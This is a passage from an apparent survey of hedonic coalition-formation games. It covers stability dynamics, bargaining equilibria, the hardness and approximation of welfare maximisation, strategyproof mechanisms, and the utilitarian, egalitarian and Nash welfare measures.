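Zech and Bullinger examine these moves in additive games in which everyone starts alone. The final partition is then individually rational and contractually individually stable. Some sequence always reaches such a partition in a number of moves linear in the number of agents, but others can be exponentially long. Long sequences occur only if some agent likes another who is indifferent to it. Otherwise, an agent who joins a coalition must like a member who likes it back, since any member who disliked it would have refused. Neither of the two will then let the other leave, so nobody moves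 more than once.

Short sequences of moves can still end with low welfare. Suppose a and b value each other at 1, b and c value each other at 10, and a and c value each other at −5. Welfare is 20 if b joins c first, but it stays at 2 if b joins a first, because a will neither let b leave nor let c in. Without vetoes, b would leave a for c and welfare would rise to 20.

### A potential based on entropy

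Cycles like the one on the tree cannot occur when the graph has every edge between the two sides, so that every baker can trade with every miller. Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games*, prove this for a class of games in which agents have types and choose among locations. An agent's utility is the number of agents of other types at its location divided by the number of its own type there, including itself. Each agent may be restricted to certain locations.

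Suppose location s has n(s) agents, of whom n₁(s) are of type 1, n₂(s) of type 2 and so on up to type q. The potential function is

Φ = Σ log [ n(s)! / (n₁(s)! · n₂(s)! · … · n_q(s)!) ],

where the sum runs over all locations. The fraction is the number of different sequences of types that result from lining up the agents at s. It is large when the types are well mixed and 1 when only one type is present. For large groups, its logarithm is close to the number of agents times the Shannon entropy of their types, a standard measure of how mixed a group is.

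Suppose an agent of type t moves from x to y. Nearly all the factorials cancel, and the potential changes by

log [ (n(y) + 1) / (n_t(y) + 1) ] − log [ n(x) / n_t(x) ].

The first fraction is 1 plus the agent's utility after the move, and the second is 1 plus its utility before the move, so the potential rises exactly when the agent gains.

In an example from Alimi and colleagues, location v has 5 bakers and 7 millers, and location w has 3 of each. A baker at w has utility 1 and would get 7/6 by moving to v. Before the move, there are 792 possible sequences at v and 20 at w, which gives 15,840 combinations. After the move, there are 1,716 and 10, which gives 17,160. The total grows by a factor of 13/12, which equals (1 + 7/6)/(1 + 1).

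Social welfare in this example is 18 both before and after the move. At a location with b bakers and m millers, the bakers' utilities add up to m and the millers' to b, so welfare equals the number of agents there. Welfare can also fall while the potential rises. Suppose one location has a baker and a miller, and another has one baker and three millers. The first baker raises its utility from 1 to 3/2 by moving to the other location, but leaves its miller with nobody to trade with. The number of combinations rises from 8 to 10, while welfare falls from 6 to 5. If the miller is free to follow, it gains by doing so, and welfare returns to 6.

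This potential also limits how long the process can take. It always lies between 0 and n log q, and Alimi and colleagues show that each gainful move raises it by at least 1/(n² + 1). The number of moves therefore grows at most in proportion to n³ log q, and with 18 bakers and millers it cannot exceed 4,055. The result answers a question left open by *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations*, which restricted only the bakers' choice of location and found an equilibrium by a special algorithm. Agents also reach an equilibrium by their own moves, even if the millers' choices are restricted too. If agents instead prefer their own type, the same function falls with every gainful move, so their moves also lead to an equilibrium.

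### A game of offers

Farsighted agents may refuse an immediate gain because they expect something better, or accept a poor offer because they expect something worse. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, models this as a bargaining game. Agents have a fixed order, and the game proceeds as follows:

1. The first agent proposes a coalition that includes itself.
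2. The other members of the proposed coalition answer in turn.
3. If all accept, the coalition forms and its members leave the game. They can neither break up nor admit anyone later. The first remaining agent then makes a proposal.
4. If a member refuses, that member makes the next proposal.

Delay does not reduce payoffs, but agents who never reach an agreement get less than they would alone. Bloch lets payoffs depend on the whole partition, but in a hedonic game past agreements matter only because they determine who is still in the game.

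A strategy is stationary if it depends only on the coalitions already formed and the current offer, not on earlier refusals. In a stationary perfect equilibrium, agents use stationary strategies and no agent could gain by acting differently at any point, including points the agents never reach.

Such an equilibrium may not exist. Bloch's example is the earlier three-agent cycle, in which 1 likes 2 best, 2 likes 3 best and 3 likes 1 best. Suppose agents 1 and 2 form a pair in equilibrium. Agent 2 would rather be with agent 3, so agent 3 must be refusing agent 2's offers. Agent 3 would refuse only if agent 1 accepted its offers. But agent 1 refuses them because it can have agent 2, whom it prefers. The same reasoning rules out the other pairs. Bloch does find equilibria in which agents remember the past. For example, an agent may accept an offer only if it has received that offer an odd number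 of times.

### Equilibria and the core

Bloch proves that a stationary equilibrium exists if the core is non-empty for the whole game and for every game that could remain after some coalitions have left. In a hedonic game, this means that every subset of agents has a core stable partition. When this condition holds, every core stable partition of the whole game is an equilibrium outcome.

In such an equilibrium, each agent proposes its own coalition in the chosen partition and refuses any other coalition that would not make it better off. If an agent proposes a different coalition T, at least one member would not gain, because T does not block the partition. That member refuses and proposes its own coalition from the partition, so the deviation achieves nothing. After a coalition leaves, the rest of the partition is still core stable among the remaining agents.

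A non-empty core for the whole game does not guarantee an equilibrium in stationary strategies. Suppose a fourth agent joins the three-agent cycle and everyone likes the coalition of all four best, so that coalition is the only core stable partition. An equilibrium must also specify what the first three agents would do if the fourth left to form a coalition alone, and no stationary strategies are in equilibrium among those three.

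When preferences include ties, agents can also reach partitions outside the core. Suppose agent 1 is equally happy with 2 or 3, agent 2 prefers 1 to 3, and agent 3 prefers 2 to 1. All of them prefer any pair to being alone and like the grand coalition least. If agent 1 proposes first, it may choose agent 3. Agent 3 accepts because agent 2 expects to get agent 1 and would refuse an offer from agent 3. This leaves agent 2 alone. Agents 2 and 3 would both prefer to be together, so {2, 3} blocks the outcome, but agent 3 is already committed to agent 1.

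Equilibria can involve delay too. If two agents both want to be together, the second can refuse the first one's offer and then make the same offer itself without ending up worse off.

The predicted partition is unique if nobody is ever indifferent and every subset of agents has a top coalition, which all its members prefer to any other coalition within that subset. The members of the first top coalition refuse everything else, because they can always propose that coalition and have it accepted. Once the other agents know that these members are unavailable, the same argument applies to the next top coalition. The agents therefore end up in the partition that the top coalition algorithm produces. Without indifference, the prediction is also unique under the more general condition that every subset has exactly one core stable partition.

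### When inefficient partitions survive

Even a unique predicted partition can have low welfare, since a core stable partition may lose most of what is attainable. If there are several core stable partitions, farsighted agents need not reach the one with the highest welfare. Suppose two men and two women can form couples, and each man's favourite is the woman who prefers the other man. A man gets 3 from his favourite and 2 from the other woman, while a woman gets 10 from her favourite and 1 from the other man. Total welfare is 8 if the men get their favourites and 24 if the women do. Both partitions are core stable, and either can be an equilibrium outcome, whoever proposes first.

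When there are ties, an equilibrium may not even be Pareto optimal, because an indifferent agent may choose to be alone although another wants its company.

Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, identify two sources of inefficiency in coalitional bargaining. One is that the agent who proposes a coalition must share the output with the other members, and so cares about its own share rather than the total. In a three-agent example adapted from their chapter, an agent alone produces nothing, any two together produce 1, and all three produce 1.2. A ringleader chooses the coalition. The members divide a fraction k of the output equally, and the ringleader keeps the rest.

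| Fraction divided equally | Ringleader's payoff in a pair | Ringleader's payoff with all three | Coalition formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 1 | 1.2 | all three |
| k = 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | all three |
| k = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | a pair |

The ringleader prefers the efficient coalition when k is below 2/3. Only the last row describes a hedonic game, because in the other rows an agent's payoff also depends on who the ringleader is. Equal division leads to an output of 1 instead of 1.2.

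Even when agents can bargain over the division, they may not form the grand coalition immediately. Ray and Vohra consider games with transfers in which the first agent to refuse an offer has some chance of making the next one. Very patient agents always form the grand coalition at once, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller coalition has a higher output per member. This condition can fail even when the core with transfers is not empty. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are the only pair that can produce 1, and all three agents together still produce 1.2. Payoffs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 are in the core. But the pair produces 0.5 per member and the grand coalition only 0.4, so the grand coalition will not always form immediately.

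The other source of inefficiency is that a coalition's payoff may depend on which other coalitions form, a possibility that hedonic games exclude. Ray and Vohra give a six-agent example in which two coalitions of three would produce a total of 8. But once three agents have joined, the next ringleader does better by forming a pair, which reduces the first coalition's output from 4 to 2. Anticipating this, the first ringleader also chooses a pair, and total output is only 7. In a hedonic game, the first coalition would keep its 4 whatever the others did.

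### Agreements that can change

Agreements in Bloch's game are irreversible. Ray and Vohra distinguish two kinds of reversible agreement. Temporary agreements expire after a fixed time, while renegotiable ones last until every member affected by a change agrees to it.

With transfers, renegotiation eventually leads to the efficient outcome in the example in which any pair produces 1. Two agents first form a pair, which guarantees each of them its current payoff. They can then admit the third agent and share the extra 0.2 without risking that the newcomer replaces one of them. Some output is still lost while only the pair is working.

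Ray and Vohra report a more general result for games without effects between coalitions. If agreements are renegotiable and there are finitely many possible outcomes, every equilibrium in pure strategies leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, provided that agents prefer to help others when doing so doesn't lower their own payoffs. Hedonic games are a special case in which each coalition can divide its payoffs in only one way. But without transfers, Pareto efficiency does not ensure high welfare. Under equal division, the pair would never admit the third agent, because their payoffs would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The outcome is Pareto efficient, but output stays at 1 instead of rising to 1.2.

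Renegotiable agreements also stop the three-agent cycle. If agents 1 and 2 are a pair, agent 2 would like to leave for agent 3, but agent 1 refuses to let it go. So the agents settle on a partition even though the core is empty. Only the welfare guarantee for Pareto optimal partitions then applies, and it can be much weaker than the guarantee for the core.

When payoffs depend on what other coalitions form, everyone can end up worse off than necessary even if agents can renegotiate. Ray and Vohra give an example in which agents 1 and 2 are partners and get 5 each, while agent 3 gets 0. All three would get 6 if each were alone. But agent 1 refuses to dissolve the partnership because agent 2 would then join agent 3, giving those two 10 each and agent 1 nothing. In a hedonic game, agent 1 would get 6 alone whatever the other two did, so it would agree to separate.

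Payments in advance would help here, since agents 2 and 3 could compensate agent 1. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, such payments do harm, because agents form bad partnerships so that the outsider will pay them to separate. That example also requires that coalitions affect one another.

### Private and club goods

Rubí-Barceló (2011), in *Efficiency and Stability in a Strategic Model of Hedonic Coalitions*, studies a hedonic game in which the efficient coalition is often too large to be stable. Agents have either high or low productivity, and a coalition's output is the sum of its members' productivities. Each member receives an equal share of the output as a private good, such as a salary. All members also enjoy the whole output as a club good, such as the prestige of a university department. In the simplest version, a member of a coalition with s agents and output Y has utility

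αY/s + (1 − α)Y,

where α is the weight of the private good. High productivity is 1, and low productivity is some number below 1. Rubí-Barceló uses individual stability, so coalitions can refuse newcomers.

If low productivity is not negative, the grand coalition has the highest welfare because every agent adds to the club good and a larger coalition lets more agents benefit from it. But existing members ignore the benefit to newcomers and may refuse to admit them because new members reduce the private shares.

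Suppose four agents have productivity 1, six have productivity 0.2, and α = 0.9.

| Partition | Utility of high-productivity agents | Welfare | Individually stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 0.988 | 9.88 | no |
| Four high and five low; one low alone | 1 | 9.2 | yes |
| Four high; six low | 1.3 | 7 | yes |

The optimum is unstable because a high-productivity agent would get 1 alone, a gain of only 0.012. After it leaves, the other three follow one at a time, and each is welcome in the new coalition. The last row of the table shows the outcome, where welfare is 29% lower than at the start. Rubí-Barceló shows that the grand coalition is stable only if there are few enough low-productivity agents. With ten agents and these values, the limit is 5.9, and this example has six.

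If low productivity is negative, the opposite problem can arise. High-productivity agents may stay in a coalition with too many low-productivity members, because an agent who left alone would lose the club good that the others produce.

The results are similar when utility is a product of powers of the two goods. They change when the goods are perfect complements, so that only the scarcer one matters. In large coalitions, the private good is scarcer. Members' shares of it add up to the coalition's output, so total utility no longer depends on how agents are divided, and the conflict between stability and efficiency largely disappears.

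### Comparing moves and offers

In the example with ten agents, Bloch's bargaining game leads to the same partition as the moves that start from the grand coalition. All members of a coalition have the same utility, and the four high-productivity agents get their highest possible utility, 1.3, in a coalition by themselves. They therefore form that coalition whoever proposes first, and the other six agents form another.

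Single-agent moves can also stop at the partition with welfare 9.2, but offers cannot lead there. None of the four high-productivity agents would gain by leaving alone, but each would raise its utility from 1 to 1.3 by leaving with the other three. Their ability to agree on a joint departure reduces total welfare.

The same happens in the earlier four-agent game in which x and y slightly prefer each other to their partners. If the agents start in the optimal partition, with welfare 36, nobody moves. In the bargaining game, x and y leave together and welfare is 22.

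Offers can lead to higher welfare than moves by single agents when agents are stuck in a coalition that is too large. On the earlier path of 100 agents, no single agent leaves the grand coalition, whose welfare is 1.98. Dividing the path into pairs gives a welfare of 50. This partition is core stable, and every subset of the path also has a core stable partition, so the pairs are an equilibrium outcome of the bargaining game.

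Neither approach predicts a lasting partition in the three-agent cycle. With single-agent moves, agent 2 leaves agent 1 for agent 3, agent 3 then leaves agent 2 for agent 1, and so on, even if newcomers need the consent of those they join. With irreversible offers, there is no stationary equilibrium. The agents settle only if a partner can stop them from leaving.

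## How hard is it to find a partition with high welfare?

A central planner who knows everyone's preferences could assign agents to coalitions directly, instead of waiting for moves or offers to settle. If utilities are additive and no values are negative, the grand coalition is optimal. Otherwise the planner has many partitions to search through, with 115,975 for ten agents and more than 50 trillion for twenty.

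Aziz, Brandt and Seedig proved that finding an optimal partition in an additive game is NP-hard, even if the values are symmetric and each is −1 or 1. An algorithm that always finds one in time polynomial in n exists only if P = NP, which most researchers doubt. So the planner may have to settle for an approximation. A c-approximation algorithm always finds a partition with at least 1/c of the highest possible welfare.

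Even a weak approximation of the maximum welfare can be hard to compute. Flammini, Kodric and Varricchio (2020), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Friends and Enemies Games*, studied enemies-first preferences, where each of n agents values a friend at 1 and an enemy at −n. They proved that approximating the maximum welfare within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for every ε above 0. For 1,000 agents and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 500.

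### The clique reduction

One might blame the enormous negative values in these games. But Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025), in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, prove the same result for symmetric games with only the values −v, 0 and 1, where v is any fixed number of at least 1. They start from the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, and turn the graph into a game as follows:

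- Each node becomes an agent, and there is one extra agent, the hub.
- The hub and every node agent value each other at 1.
- Two node agents value each other at 0 if an edge joins them, and at −v if not.

Only the hub's coalition can have positive welfare. Each node agent in it adds 2, and each pair of node agents without an edge subtracts 2v. Removing one agent of such a pair from the coalition subtracts 2 and adds back at least 2v, so welfare doesn't fall. Repeating this until no such pair remains leaves the hub with a clique, and welfare equals twice the size of the clique.

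Suppose the graph has four nodes, a, b, c and d, with edges between every pair of a, b and c, and one edge from c to d. With v = 1, the coalition of all five agents has welfare 8 − 4 = 4, where the 4 is subtracted because d has no edge to a or b. Removing d raises welfare to 6, twice the size of the largest clique.

In general, the highest possible welfare is twice the size of the largest clique, and given a partition with welfare W, one can quickly find a clique of at least W/2 nodes. Approximating the highest welfare would therefore approximate the largest clique equally well. Zuckerman proved in 2006 that approximating the largest clique within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard.

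The result also holds for asymmetric games in which every value is −1 or 1. When v = 1, replacing the two 0s in a pair that has value 0 with a 1 in one direction and a −1 in the other doesn't change the planner's problem, because the two values still sum to 0. For symmetric games with values −1 and 1, Bullinger and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum.

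Maximising welfare remains hard under other welfare measures. Pagano and Schlenga prove that maximising Nash welfare is also NP-hard. In *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games*, Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio (2026) obtain the n^(1−ε) barrier for the utility of the worst-off agent under enemies-first preferences.

### Forming only pairs

A simple method comes close to this barrier. The planner forms pairs so that their total value is as high as possible and leaves everyone else on their own. Efficient algorithms for this problem, called maximum-weight matching, have existed since the 1960s. In a symmetric additive game, the resulting partition always has at least 1/n of the highest possible welfare.

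To see why, treat the k members of an optimal coalition as teams in a round-robin tournament. Every pair of teams can meet exactly once in k − 1 rounds if k is even, or in k rounds, with one team resting in each, if k is odd. Each round is a set of separate pairs, and the most valuable round has at least 1/k of the coalition's total value. Choosing that round in every optimal coalition gives a matching with at least 1/n of the optimal welfare, and the planner's matching is at least as good.

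The earlier game in which ten agents all value each other at 1 is close to the worst case, since splitting the agents into five pairs gives only a ninth of the optimal welfare. The planner could let agents improve on the pairs by switching coalitions themselves, but this may take too long, because finding a Nash stable partition is PLS-complete.

The loss from using only pairs grows with the size of the optimal coalitions, so it is smaller when coalition size is limited. *Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size* (Levinger, Hazon and colleagues, 2024) considers travellers who share cars with k seats and have non-negative values for each other. With two seats, matching is optimal. With three or more, finding the optimum is NP-hard even if all values are 0 or 1. The tournament argument shows that pairs achieve at least 1/k of the optimal welfare if k is odd and 1/(k − 1) if k is even.

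Levinger and colleagues also give an algorithm that continues after the first matching. It adds lone travellers to pairs, then to groups of three, and so on until the cars are full. They prove that when values are 0 or 1, it achieves at least 1/(k − 1) of the optimal welfare for every k ≥ 3. This follows because the resulting welfare is at least the number of travellers who have company in the optimum, and each of those has at most k − 1 friends there. For cars with four seats, the algorithm's guarantee cannot be improved. Given four mutual friends, the algorithm forms two pairs and stops, because it never merges two pairs, so welfare is 4, whereas putting all four in one car would give 12.

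### When negative values do not dominate

The planner can do much better if the values of all pairs add up to zero or more, even if some pairs dislike each other strongly. For this case, Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar use a result about correlation clustering, the problem of dividing objects so that similar ones are together and dissimilar ones apart.

In a symmetric game, let the clustering score K of a partition be the total value of the pairs inside coalitions minus the total value of the pairs it separates. Separating two enemies thus earns points, whereas it adds nothing to welfare. If T is the total value of all pairs, then

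SW(π) = K(π) + T.

T is the same for every partition, so the partition with the highest score also has the highest welfare. But a partition with a nearly optimal score can have welfare that is far from optimal. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value each other at 1, agents 1 and 3 at −99, and agents 2 and 3 at 0. The best partition pairs 1 with 2 and has a score of 100. Keeping everyone apart still has a score of 98, because it also separates agents 1 and 3. Adding T, which is −98, gives a welfare of 2 for the best partition and 0 for keeping everyone apart.

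If T is not negative, this cannot happen. Adding the same non-negative number to both scores only brings their ratio closer to 1, so any approximation of the score is at least as good an approximation of welfare.

Charikar and Wirth had already found an efficient randomised algorithm that approximates the best score among partitions into two coalitions within a factor of order log n. Restricting the partition to two coalitions loses at most another factor of 2. To see this, take an optimal partition with welfare W and assign each of its coalitions to one of two large coalitions by a coin toss. Every pair that was together stays together, while each separated pair is reunited with probability 1/2, so the expected welfare is W/2 + T, which is at least W/2. Together, these steps give a randomised O(log n)-approximation of welfare.

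In the clique reduction, T is non-negative only if the graph has no more missing edges than nodes. Such a graph has a clique containing at least a third of its nodes, and a simple greedy algorithm finds one. The hard games come from graphs with many more missing edges.

### Random compatibility

Many games with enemies-first preferences are also easier than the worst case. Suppose each pair of agents is compatible with a fixed probability q, independently of other pairs, and that two agents value each other at 1 if compatible and −n if not. An optimal partition then consists of cliques of compatible agents. Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar analyse a greedy algorithm that builds one clique at a time, adding compatible agents until nobody else fits. It stops when the cliques become too small and puts each remaining agent in a coalition alone.

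With high probability, this places almost all agents in cliques of about half the logarithm of n to base 1/q. The largest clique in the graph is only a constant factor larger, so the algorithm achieves a constant fraction of the optimum. For a million agents and q = 1/2, the greedy cliques would have 10 members, each with a utility of 9. The graph almost certainly has no clique of more than 40, so no partition could give agents an average utility above 39. Worst-case games are hard because they can contain one very large clique hidden among many small ones, which almost never happens in a random graph of this kind.

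A more realistic model divides agents into k roles, such as designer or engineer, with about the same number of agents in each. A team can have at most one agent per role, and two agents with different roles are incompatible with probability p.

- If p is at most of order 1/k, the greedy algorithm builds nearly complete teams. With ten equally large roles and many agents, it achieves close to 90% of the optimum or more.
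- If p stays fixed as the number of roles grows, complete teams become very unlikely. The algorithm then splits the roles into groups of about 1/p and builds teams within each group. With 11 roles and p = 1/3, it uses three groups of three roles and one of two. This achieves the optimum up to a factor of order log n.

These guarantees assume that incompatibilities are independent. If agents' dislikes follow a pattern, as when two departments are feuding, the guarantees don't apply.

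### Why pairs do well when utilities are averages

Maximising welfare is also NP-hard in fractional games. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues prove this for symmetric values of 0 and 1 in *Welfare Maximization in Fractional Hedonic Games* (2015). They consider agents of three types who are friends only with agents of other types. No coalition can then have an average utility above 2/3, and a coalition reaches 2/3 only if it can be split into triangles of friends. The welfare of n agents can therefore reach 2n/3 only if they can all be divided into such triangles, and deciding whether they can is NP-complete.

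Unlike in additive games, the planner can always get a constant fraction of the optimum. Aziz and colleagues showed that, with values of 0 and 1, forming as many pairs of friends as possible achieves at least half of the optimum. Even pairing friends in any order until no two remaining agents are friends achieves a quarter. They also showed that, in symmetric games with other values, maximum-weight matching achieves a quarter. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (Flammini, Kodric and colleagues, 2021) raised this to a half.

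*The Power of Matching for Online Fractional Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, Romen and Schlenga, 2025) gives a much shorter proof, which again compares a coalition with the pairs inside it. If the pairs in a coalition of k agents have total value t, then by the tournament argument some matching inside the coalition has value at least t/k. The table shows what this bound implies under each formula.

| Utilities | Welfare of the coalition | Welfare of the best pairs is at least | Guaranteed share |
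|---|---|---|---|
| Additively separable | 2t | 2t/k | 1/k |
| Fractional | 2t/k | t/k | 1/2 |
| Modified fractional | 2t/(k − 1) | 2t/k | (k − 1)/k |

Under additive utilities, large coalitions are valuable because members can enjoy many friendships in full. Averaging removes this advantage, so the loss no longer grows with k. Under the fractional formula, the best share that pairs can guarantee is one half, since a clique of n agents has welfare n − 1 and pairs have at most n/2. Under the modified formula, the share is at least 2/3, and triangles are the worst case. When k is even, only k − 1 rounds are needed and pairs lose nothing.

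No known efficient algorithm guarantees more than half of the maximum welfare in every fractional game, but researchers have not shown that such an algorithm is impossible.

### Networks that resemble trees

An optimal partition can be found efficiently for some kinds of friendship graph. *Maximizing Utilitarian and Egalitarian Welfare of Fractional Hedonic Games on Tree-like Graphs* (Hanaka, Ikeyama and Ono, 2023) studies block graphs, in which cliques of friends overlap in at most one agent and never form a ring. When all friendships have value 1, some optimal partition of a block graph consists only of cliques and stars. For example, two triangles that share an agent have welfare 12/5 = 2.4 as one coalition, but 3 when split into a triangle and a pair. An algorithm can find an optimal partition in polynomial time by working from the outer cliques inwards.

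Hanaka and colleagues also give an algorithm for graphs of bounded treewidth, a number that measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree and 2 for a ring. If all friendships have equal value, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in n for any fixed treewidth, although the exponent grows with the treewidth. If values differ, the running time also grows with the largest value. Hanaka and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial algorithm exists in that case.

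Finding a partition with maximum welfare is NP-hard even when every agent has exactly three friends. It is also NP-hard on bipartite graphs, although the best Nash stable partition of a bipartite graph always has welfare within 3% of the optimum.

### Agents who arrive one at a time

A planner may have to place agents permanently before knowing who will come later. Suppose agents 1 and 2 arrive first and value each other at 1. If the planner keeps them apart and nobody else arrives, all attainable welfare is lost. If the planner pairs them, agent 3 may arrive, whose mutual value is 100 with agent 1 and −1,000 with agent 2. Under fractional utilities, welfare is then at most 1, whereas pairing agents 1 and 3 would have given 100. For fractional games with the worst possible order of arrival, the best guaranteed fraction of the maximum welfare is the smallest non-zero absolute value divided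 by four times the largest. If absolute values range from 1 to 100, this is 1/400.

Bullinger, Romen and Schlenga examine two ways to escape this dependence. If the planner may dissolve a coalition into single agents at any time, an algorithm that forms only pairs always achieves at least 1/(6 + 4√2), or about 8.6%, of the optimal welfare. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee more. The best online matching algorithm guarantees twice this share of the welfare of the best matching. The share is halved when compared with the optimum over all partitions, because the best matching can have as little as half the optimal welfare.

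Their other approach keeps placements final but assumes that agents arrive in random order. A randomised algorithm then achieves a share of the optimum that approaches 1/6 as n grows, and no algorithm can guarantee more than 1/3. The upper limit comes from an agent a who meets ever more valuable partners, each worth so much more than the last that only the most valuable one matters. To get a third of the optimum on average, the algorithm must have paired a with somebody about two thirds of the time, so a is still free only about a third of the time if a far more valuable partner then arrives.

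Results for additive games are weaker, as they are when the planner knows everyone in advance. Bullinger and Romen (2023) show in *Online Coalition Formation under Random Arrival or Coalition Dissolution* that placing each newcomer in the best available coalition achieves a share of order 1/n² of the maximum welfare under random arrival. A planner who can dissolve coalitions can achieve a share of order 1/n, about as much as an efficient algorithm can guarantee with full information.

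### Agents who may misreport their values

The planner usually has to ask agents for their values, and agents may lie. A mechanism is a rule that turns reported values into a partition. It is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Flammini and colleagues (2021) study how much this requirement lowers welfare when the planner cannot use payments.

Requiring stability can reduce welfare by an unbounded factor, even with only three agents. For example, agent 1 values agent 2 at 0.001, and agent 3 values agent 2 at 0.9. Agent 2 dislikes agent 3, and all other values are 0.

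If agent 2 reports a value of −1 for agent 3, putting the two together gives negative welfare. The optimum is then 0.001, and the planner must keep them apart to get any share of it. Suppose instead that agent 2's true value for agent 3 is only −0.001. The optimum is then to put all three agents together, with welfare 0.9. But if the planner does this, agent 2 gains by reporting −1. A strategyproof mechanism must therefore separate agents 2 and 3 here too, so welfare is at most 0.001. Replacing 0.001 with smaller numbers makes the ratio of the optimum to the mechanism's welfare as large as we like. Flammini and colleagues prove that randomising doesn't help.

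Restricting the possible values limits the welfare loss. The table shows the worst-case ratio of the optimal welfare to the welfare achieved by the best strategyproof mechanism.

| Possible values | Additively separable | Fractional |
|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 1 | unbounded | unbounded |
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | n/2 |
| −1, 0 or 1 | between n − 2 and order n² | between 2 and order n |
| −1, 0 or 1, randomised | between 2 and order n | between 3/2 and 8 |
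| 0 or 1 | 1 | between 6/5 and 2 |

(Except in the first row and the row marked "randomised", the fractional lower bounds are for deterministic mechanisms.)

When no value is negative, the planner can ignore all reports and form the grand coalition. This maximizes welfare under additive utilities. Under fractional utilities, the optimal welfare can be n/2 times higher, but no deterministic strategyproof mechanism has a better worst-case guarantee. In any other partition, some agent may be separated from the only agent it values, and it could then exaggerate that value until the planner has to put the two together.

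The loss also depends on whether the mechanism must be computationally efficient. For enemies-first preferences, Flammini, Kodric and Varricchio give an efficient strategyproof mechanism that achieves at least 1/((1 + √2)n) of the optimum. The 2022 journal version of their paper adds one that always achieves at least 1/(1 + √2), or about 41%, but takes exponential time. So in these games, most of the worst-case loss comes from the limit on computing time, and strategyproofness accounts for at most a factor of about 2.4. For friends-first preferences, the 2020 version gives a deterministic mechanism with an approximation factor of n and a randomised one with a factor of 4.

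Strategyproofness may also be too strong a requirement, because an agent often cannot work out which lie would help it. In *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, Ferraioli, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025) assume that agents compare only the best and worst outcomes that each report could lead to. A mechanism is not obviously manipulable if no lie improves either of these. When values can be any numbers, every mechanism that maximises welfare has this property. Intuitively, the other agents could report values large enough to outweigh any one agent's report, so that report doesn't change the range of coalitions the agent might end up in.

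Ferraioli and colleagues also give efficient mechanisms of this kind that guarantee 1/n of the optimum in additive games and 1/2 in fractional ones. Matching achieves the same shares when the planner knows all values. The positive result for optimal mechanisms can fail if only a few values are possible. With ten agents and additive values of −x, 0 and 1, with x above 1, an optimal mechanism that is not obviously manipulable exists only if x is at least 17. For friends-first preferences, *Non-obvious Manipulability in Hedonic Games with Friends Appreciation Preferences* (Flammini, Fomenko and Varricchio, 2025) shows that finding the optimum is NP-hard and gives an efficient mechanism whose approximation factor approaches 4 as n grows.

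### Pareto optimality is easier to reach

Finding a Pareto optimal partition is often much easier, since serial dictatorship does so quickly in additive games without zero values. But the price of Pareto optimality can be infinite in these games. In the earlier triangle with values 1, 1 and −3, serial dictatorship may return the grand coalition, with welfare −2, while maximum-weight matching finds the optimum, with welfare 2.

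Matching never produces negative welfare, since the planner can always leave agents alone, but the resulting partition is not always Pareto optimal. The planner could try to make Pareto improvements until none remain, but in a symmetric additive game the result would also be individually rational, and finding a partition that is both Pareto optimal and individually rational is NP-hard.

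## Does the trade-off change when welfare gives weight to the worst off?

A partition with the highest total utility can give one agent zero utility. Suppose four agents have enemies-first preferences, so each values a friend at 1 and an enemy at −4. Agents a, b and c are friends with one another, and d's only friend is b. No agent accepts a coalition that contains an enemy, and only two of the partitions that avoid such coalitions are Pareto optimal.

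| Partition | Utilities of a, b, c, d | Total | Lowest utility | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c}, {d} | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, c}, {b, d} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Egalitarian welfare is the lowest utility of any agent. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of all agents' utilities. Both favour the second partition, in which no agent is alone.

Two partitions can have the same total utility even if only one of them leaves someone out. Aziz and colleagues describe a fractional game with four mutual friends and a fifth agent who is friends with only one of them. If the four stay together and the fifth is alone, total utility is 3. If the fifth agent instead pairs with its friend and the other three stay together, the total is still 3, but everyone gets at least 1/2.

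### What each measure assumes

Utilitarian welfare requires agents' utilities to be measured in a common unit, while egalitarian welfare requires only that we can tell which of two agents is worse off. Nash welfare requires neither. If we multiply one agent's utilities by 4, the Nash welfare of every partition is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking of partitions stays the same.

Suppose two partitions differ only in the utilities of agents 1 and 2, and everyone else has a utility of at least 10. The last two columns show the effect of multiplying agent 1's utilities by 4.

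| | Partition A | Partition B | A, rescaled | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of agents 1 and 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 1.5 | 4, 4 | 8, 1.5 |
| Sum | 5 | 3.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Lowest | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 1.73 | 4 | 3.46 |

Rescaling reverses the ranking by sum and the ranking by lowest utility, but A always has the higher geometric mean.

Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to one agent's utilities can change the ranking of partitions. In hedonic games, the zero is the utility of being alone. Pagano and Schlenga therefore define Nash welfare only for individually rational partitions, since two negative utilities would otherwise multiply to a positive number. They use the geometric mean instead of the product so that halving everyone's utility halves welfare, whatever the number of agents.

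Unlike utilitarian welfare, Nash welfare depends on how a pair shares the value of being together. In an example from Pagano and Schlenga, a values b at 4 and c values d at 4, but b values a at 0 and d values c at 0. Agents a and c value each other at 1, as do b and d, and the other two pairs have value −10. Pairing a with b and c with d gives a total of 8 but a Nash welfare of 0, while pairing a with c and b with d gives a total of 4 and a Nash welfare of 1. If a could transfer 2 units to b, and c could transfer 2 to d, the first partition would give everyone 2 and be better than the second on every measure.

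### Stability from positive utilities

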